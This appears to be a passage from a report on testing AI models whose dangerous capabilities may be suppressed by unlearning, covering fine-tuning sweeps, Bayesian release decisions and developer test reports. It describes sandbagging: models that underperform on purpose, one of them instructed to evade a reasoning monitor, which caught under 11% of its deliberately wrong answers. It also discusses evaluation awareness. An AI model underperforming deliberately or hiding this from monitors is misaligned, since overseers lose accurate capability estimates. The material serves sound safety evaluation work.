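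Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true loss on all four benchmarks. For MMLU, they could make the prediction from models trained with 4.3 times less compute. The figure was 3.9 times for school mathematics, but only about 2 times for the other two benchmarks.

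The paper tested the method only on checkpoints that differed in size and amount of pretraining, not on suppressed models, and it warns that the predictions may not transfer to models trained in other ways. One reason to doubt that they would is that the formula uses pretraining loss to summarize what a model can do, but unlearning can push a hazard score to chance while barely changing the loss on ordinary text. Whether the law holds for suppressed models appears to be an open question.

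Later work has mostly made it harder to identify a single point at which an ability emerges. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models of the same size can succeed or fail at a task depending on the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness in when an ability appears during training, using ten seeds for each of five small models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that nobody knows whether fine-tuning unlocks an ability that is already there or makes it appear sooner.

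*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the high end of what post-training gets out of models with similar pretraining compute, which is closer to what a release decision needs than one expected score. Such an estimate, made from ordinary models, could serve as a reference for a suspicious one. If the suspicious model scores below it, that is only a reason to test further, as with Yew in the auditing game.

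### Reporting the score against the budget

A single score after fine-tuning hides most of what an evaluator has learned. A curve of score against budget is more useful, with a control model that never learned the material beside it. Here is an invented example, with accuracy on a four-choice test:

| Training steps | Tested model, lowest rate only | Tested model, best of sweep | Control, best of sweep |
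|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 27% |
| 16 | 26% | 31% | 28% |
| 64 | 26% | 48% | 29% |
| 256 | 27% | 61% | 33% |
| 1,024 | 33% | 63% | 41% |

Each entry is the best score within that many steps, so the scores in a column never fall as steps increase. The evaluator runs the same sweep of settings on both models and chooses among them using separate questions, to avoid inflating the scores.

With only the lowest rate, the tested model appears to lack the knowledge for the first 256 steps. In the sweep, the understatement *U(b)* is 22 points after 64 steps and 37 after 1,024. Subtracting the control's gain gives a rough estimate of recovered knowledge: 20 points after 64 steps, 29 after 256 and 23 after 1,024. The last figure is lower because the control has begun to learn material that the tested model had already recovered. The early part of the curve is therefore the best place to look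 for surviving knowledge. The far end is more useful for assessing the risk from a patient attacker.

The table should list the training data, the type of update, the optimiser, the learning rates and the number of seeds. It should also give a general-ability score for each run, so that readers can tell whether a model failed to learn or was damaged by the training.

### What a flat curve shows

If the tested model had stayed between 26% and 28% throughout, that would show that none of the recipes tried had raised its score within 1,024 steps. It would be reasonable evidence that an attacker with the same data and budget would also fail, but it would not show that the knowledge was gone.

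The clearest counterexample is SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues also applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any unlearning, so the model still had all its knowledge and answered about 51% of the questions correctly. With α at 10,000, fine-tuning broke the model at every rate, leaving average scores between 18% and 24%. They count a broken model as a successful defence because an attacker wants a model that works, but an evaluator who wants to know what is in the weights should count those runs as failed tests.

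The control can expose some of these cases. If the control's scores improve and the tested model's don't, something is probably interfering with the training, since an ordinary model that lacked the knowledge should learn about as fast as the control. If neither improves, the recipe may be too weak to teach or recover anything. The evaluator can check this by running the recipe on a model known to have the knowledge, such as a copy from before the unlearning or a password-locked model. A flat curve is much more informative if the same recipe has already brought out the knowledge in such a model.

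## What a low score is worth in a release decision

Few evaluators have a control model and a full sweep of training settings. More often, whoever decides on a release knows only that the unmodified model scored low and roughly how its developer trained it. They can use Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, to work out how much that score should change their view.

### The same score with and without suppression

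Call a model capable if, after fine-tuning, it could give an attacker serious help. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Before the test, the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is capable. An incapable model scores low 95% of the time. If *m* is the chance that a capable model scores low, then

P(capable | low score) = 0.3*m* / (0.3*m* + 0.7 × 0.95)

Without suppression, the probability *m* that a capable model scores low might be 10%, and a low score cuts the chance that the model has the hazardous capability from 30% to about 4%. If suppression raises *m* to 90%, the chance stays near 29%. The test then barely separates a suppressed model from one that lacks the capability, because both score low almost equally often.

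Evaluators often don't know whether a model is suppressed. If a share *s* of capable models are, then *m* = 0.1 + 0.8*s*, and the results are:

| Share of capable models that are suppressed | Chance that the model is capable after a low score | Chance after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 89% |
| 10% | 8% | 88% |
| 25% | 12% | 86% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 100% | 29% | 46% |

A high score remains strong evidence even when half of the capable models are suppressed. It is weaker evidence in the last row, because a suppressed model is only twice as likely as an incapable one to get a high score (10% against 5%). A stricter test would strengthen it. If only 1% of incapable models passed and suppressed models still passed 10% of the time, a model with a high score would have an 81% chance of being capable.

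High scores can mislead too, mainly when a model has seen the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks earlier exposure to the flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. But it did much better than its predecessor on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, so memory doesn't explain the whole result.

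To turn these probabilities into a decision, suppose that releasing the weights brings a benefit *B*, and that it also causes harm *H* if the model is capable. Release is worthwhile if

P(capable) × *H* < *B*

If the harm would be ten times the benefit, the developer should release only when the chance is below 10%. A low score is then enough if 10% of capable models are suppressed, but not if 25% are, and the threshold is about 18%. The decision therefore depends on what the evaluator knows about the model's training. If the developer has applied unlearning to the tested subject, the last row applies, and the low score should carry almost no weight.

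Testing the model again after fine-tuning can restore much of the lost information. In the last row, a model with a low score still has a 29% chance of being capable. If 90% of incapable models still score low after fine-tuning, and the training recipe fails to bring out the capability in only 15% of suppressed capable models, a second low score reduces that chance to about 6%. If the recipe fails for 70% of them, the chance falls only to 24%. This assumes that the two tests fail independently, which would be wrong for a model that its developer had both trained to unlearn the capability and immunized against fine-tuning.

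### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how a developer can use tests of a fine-tuned model in a release decision. It addresses two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second question is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

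Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model mainly by continuing its reinforcement learning. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to near zero while largely preserving its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public, internal and artificial data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

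The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of o3 on one test and lower on all the others. In four more tests with SecureBio, the two models performed about equally on average. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

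The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, repeated attempts and letting the model choose among several next steps. None of these raised the cybersecurity score by more than four percentage points. Most failures were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach, and a few hundred hacking exercises would not easily fix them.

The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but often only by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and within the margin of error of all three on long-form questions about biological threats. It was clearly better on one troubleshooting test.

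OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after robust fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The results are good evidence of what an attacker with the assumed budget could achieve, but the researchers list several reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their tools were simple, and their training data were fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They did not try further pretraining on the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out.

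They have some evidence that such pretraining would bring no quick gain. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. After both models received the same anti-refusal training, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This suggests that the filtering removed little useful knowledge, so putting the data back may add little. But this is only one comparison, and the two models may differ in other ways.

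Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so their study probably overstates how far gpt-oss moved beyond them. For this decision, that error favors caution. The researchers acknowledge that comparing each release with existing open models has another weakness. If every release raises the best open score by three points, no single release looks important, but ten of them raise it by 30. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on the score.

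The study dates from August 2025. Comparable tests of open-weight models released in 2026 seem to be rare or unpublished, although those models are stronger and users can fine-tune them just as freely.

### Which version of a closed model gets tested

Before testing a closed model, developers can remove two layers of protection. They can switch off classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies, and they can also avoid trained refusals by testing a helpful-only model. Unlike gpt-oss, neither version has had extra training in the hazardous subject.

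Recent reports from developers and outside testers cover several of these versions:

| Model | Subject | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cybersecurity | Safeguards off |
| Claude Opus 5 | Influence campaigns | Helpful-only, and fully trained |
| GPT-6 Astra | Biology, tests for the High level | Safety-trained, with refusals counted as successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Biology, tests for the Critical level | Safety-trained and helpful-only |
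| GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Production safeguards off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology, tested by SecureBio | Classifiers off, all biology safeguards off, and full safeguards |

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 without safeguards was somewhat better than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests. In July, it reported that the fully trained Opus 5 kept refusing in the influence-campaign test. The helpful-only version did not refuse, but it still fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign by itself. The helpful-only result is much better evidence of a limit on capability than refusals are.

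Anthropic also sells some models in two forms. It describes Claude Fable 5 as the form for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests it reported. A customer with access to Mythos can use abilities that a test of Fable would miss.

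Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly defines its danger thresholds as the capability levels at which models "without additional mitigations" could pose severe risk. A test of a model that still has its mitigations could not by itself show whether the model had reached such a level.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show what a helpful-only version adds. For the Critical level in biology, which concerns help for experts developing novel threats, OpenAI gives scores for both versions on three new prediction tasks:

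| Task | Safety-trained | Helpful-only | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The two versions score about the same, and neither is near a threshold, so refusals do not explain the low scores. But OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and says that more prompting or fine-tuning could bring out further abilities. It says it tried to elicit abilities through prompting and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and manages its steps), but does not mention fine-tuning for the hazard.

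On a High-level test of laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as successes. Both scores are below the expert threshold of 54%. Counting refusals this way is useful here because it shows that Astra would have fallen short even if it had known the answer to every question it refused.

### Outside tests and government tests

Outside testers also try several versions of a model. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of four versions of OpenAI's November 2026 model, each with different safeguards. With refused questions excluded, the safeguards made little difference to scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which ranged from about 59% to 62%.

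Refusal rates were far less stable. One SecureBio test measures whether an agent can evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of the test's requests, while previous pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100%. The version with no biology safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test. An evaluator who saw only the updated version's refusals would not have learned how well the model could evade screening.

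Refusals can also change after release. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. A refusal rate measured at launch may therefore be out of date within months, even as a measure of willingness to answer.

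Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cybersecurity abilities before deployment. The UK government's AI Security Institute also examined how easily monitors could follow Astra's reasoning. OpenAI reports that the Institute had limited time and could not complete the part involving longer tasks with tools.

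Short access limits what outside testers can do. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. That was enough time to find a serious gap in the model's refusals, but it would be very little for a fine-tuning sweep across several hazards, even if the developer let them train the model.

### When a fine-tuned test is necessary

The case for requiring tests of fine-tuned versions is strongest when users can fine-tune the model themselves, because a test without fine-tuning does not cover the product the developer is releasing. OpenAI accepts this for open-weight models and says a rigorous assessment should include reasonable ways an attacker could modify the model.

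The main objection to requiring fine-tuning tests before release is cost. Few developers have OpenAI's training infrastructure or a seven-figure computing budget, and gpt-oss gained little in cybersecurity from the fine-tuning. A strict rule might stop small laboratories from releasing models that pose no serious danger.

But the short supervised runs that restored unlearned biology and password-locked abilities cost far less than OpenAI's budget, and they address the most likely reason for a misleading score. OpenAI could also confirm that its cybersecurity gain was small only by training the model. It would be reasonable to require a short fine-tuning sweep for every open-weight model that could plausibly be dangerous, and expensive reinforcement learning only for those near a threshold. Models offered for hosted fine-tuning need the same sweep, although a developer that can screen customers'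 data and withdraw their models can tolerate somewhat more uncertainty.

Many people would consider strong prompting of a helpful-only version a sufficient test for closed models that customers cannot fine-tune. Such customers can only try to get past the refusals and classifiers, and the helpful-only version already lacks the refusals. Wallace and colleagues therefore used helpful-only o3 to get an upper estimate of what attackers could obtain through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. A developer can also reuse one helpful-only model to test for many hazards.

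This argument works if only refusal is lowering the score. It fails for a sandbagging model. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, anti-refusal training did not restore the scores of sandbagging models. Astra's results also weaken the case for catching such a model by reading its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP and avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a software-engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

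The scores of later models are harder to interpret as a result. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's High-level biology tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that this awareness, or sandbagging, might have affected the scores. SecureBio's results give that worry little support, because the model improved by about three points on the virology test and did worse on some others, and such mixed results could easily arise without sandbagging. Still, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

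Prompting a helpful-only model is a good default test for closed models, but developers should add a brief fine-tuning check on the most serious hazards, which they can do because they hold the weights. The check would train the model on correct demonstrations of the tested task. If nobody can write these demonstrations, a low score from a helpful-only model remains weaker evidence than it looks.

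Another view is that quick tests should only decide which models to test further, and never clear a model for release. A developer with many checkpoints has to choose which to examine, and a ranking can help even if the individual scores are inaccurate. High scores also deserve attention first because they are hard to explain without real ability.

Suppression puts a dangerous model at the bottom of a ranking by test score. In a hypothetical example, five of 20 models are capable, and unlearning has reduced the score of one of the five to chance. The developer can run only six fine-tuned tests. If it tests the six highest scorers, it finds the other four capable models but misses the suppressed one. If it tests the top four and picks two at random from the remaining 16, it has a 12.5% chance of including the suppressed model. If training records show that only three of those 16 went through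 unlearning, picking two of the three raises the chance to 67%.

Signals that take little effort to collect are therefore a sound way to choose which models to test, as long as evaluators also test any model whose training included suppression, even if it scores low. An outside evaluator without training records has to rely on random checks, so developers have a strong reason to share those records.

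### Overstating the danger

Testing a fine-tuned model can also overstate how dangerous it would be in most attackers' hands, because evaluators may have better data, more computing power and much more skill. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Their score is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a novice could get from the model than to a prediction of what a typical novice would get.

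A model that succeeds on a test may also be impractical to use in an attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional cybersecurity challenges. A well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

Adjusting for refusals can also overstate ability. On OpenAI's practical-biology test, Astra scored 63% if the 16 questions it refused or only partly answered are counted as wrong, and 90% if they are counted as right. If it would have got half of them right, its score would be about 77%, below the expert baseline of 80%. It would need 10 of the 16 to reach that baseline. OpenAI's upper limit of 90% is appropriate for a cautious decision, but testing a helpful-only version could show how many of the 16 questions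 the model can answer correctly.

Trials with people measure more directly how much a model would help a likely attacker. In one by Anthropic, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. A trial with groups this small can detect only a large effect, and this one measured planning, which is easier than laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

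An overestimate can lead a developer to withhold a useful open model, or restrict a closed one, because of a danger that few people could bring about. One remedy is to report results for several fine-tuning budgets, so that decision-makers can see what a hobbyist could achieve and what a well-funded team could. The larger budget deserves more weight when the release can't be reversed. The developer of a closed model can start from the attackers it expects today and tighten access if they improve. Published weights remain available as training data accumulate and computing gets cheaper, so a fine-tuning run that only a leading laboratory can manage this year may later be possible for many more people.
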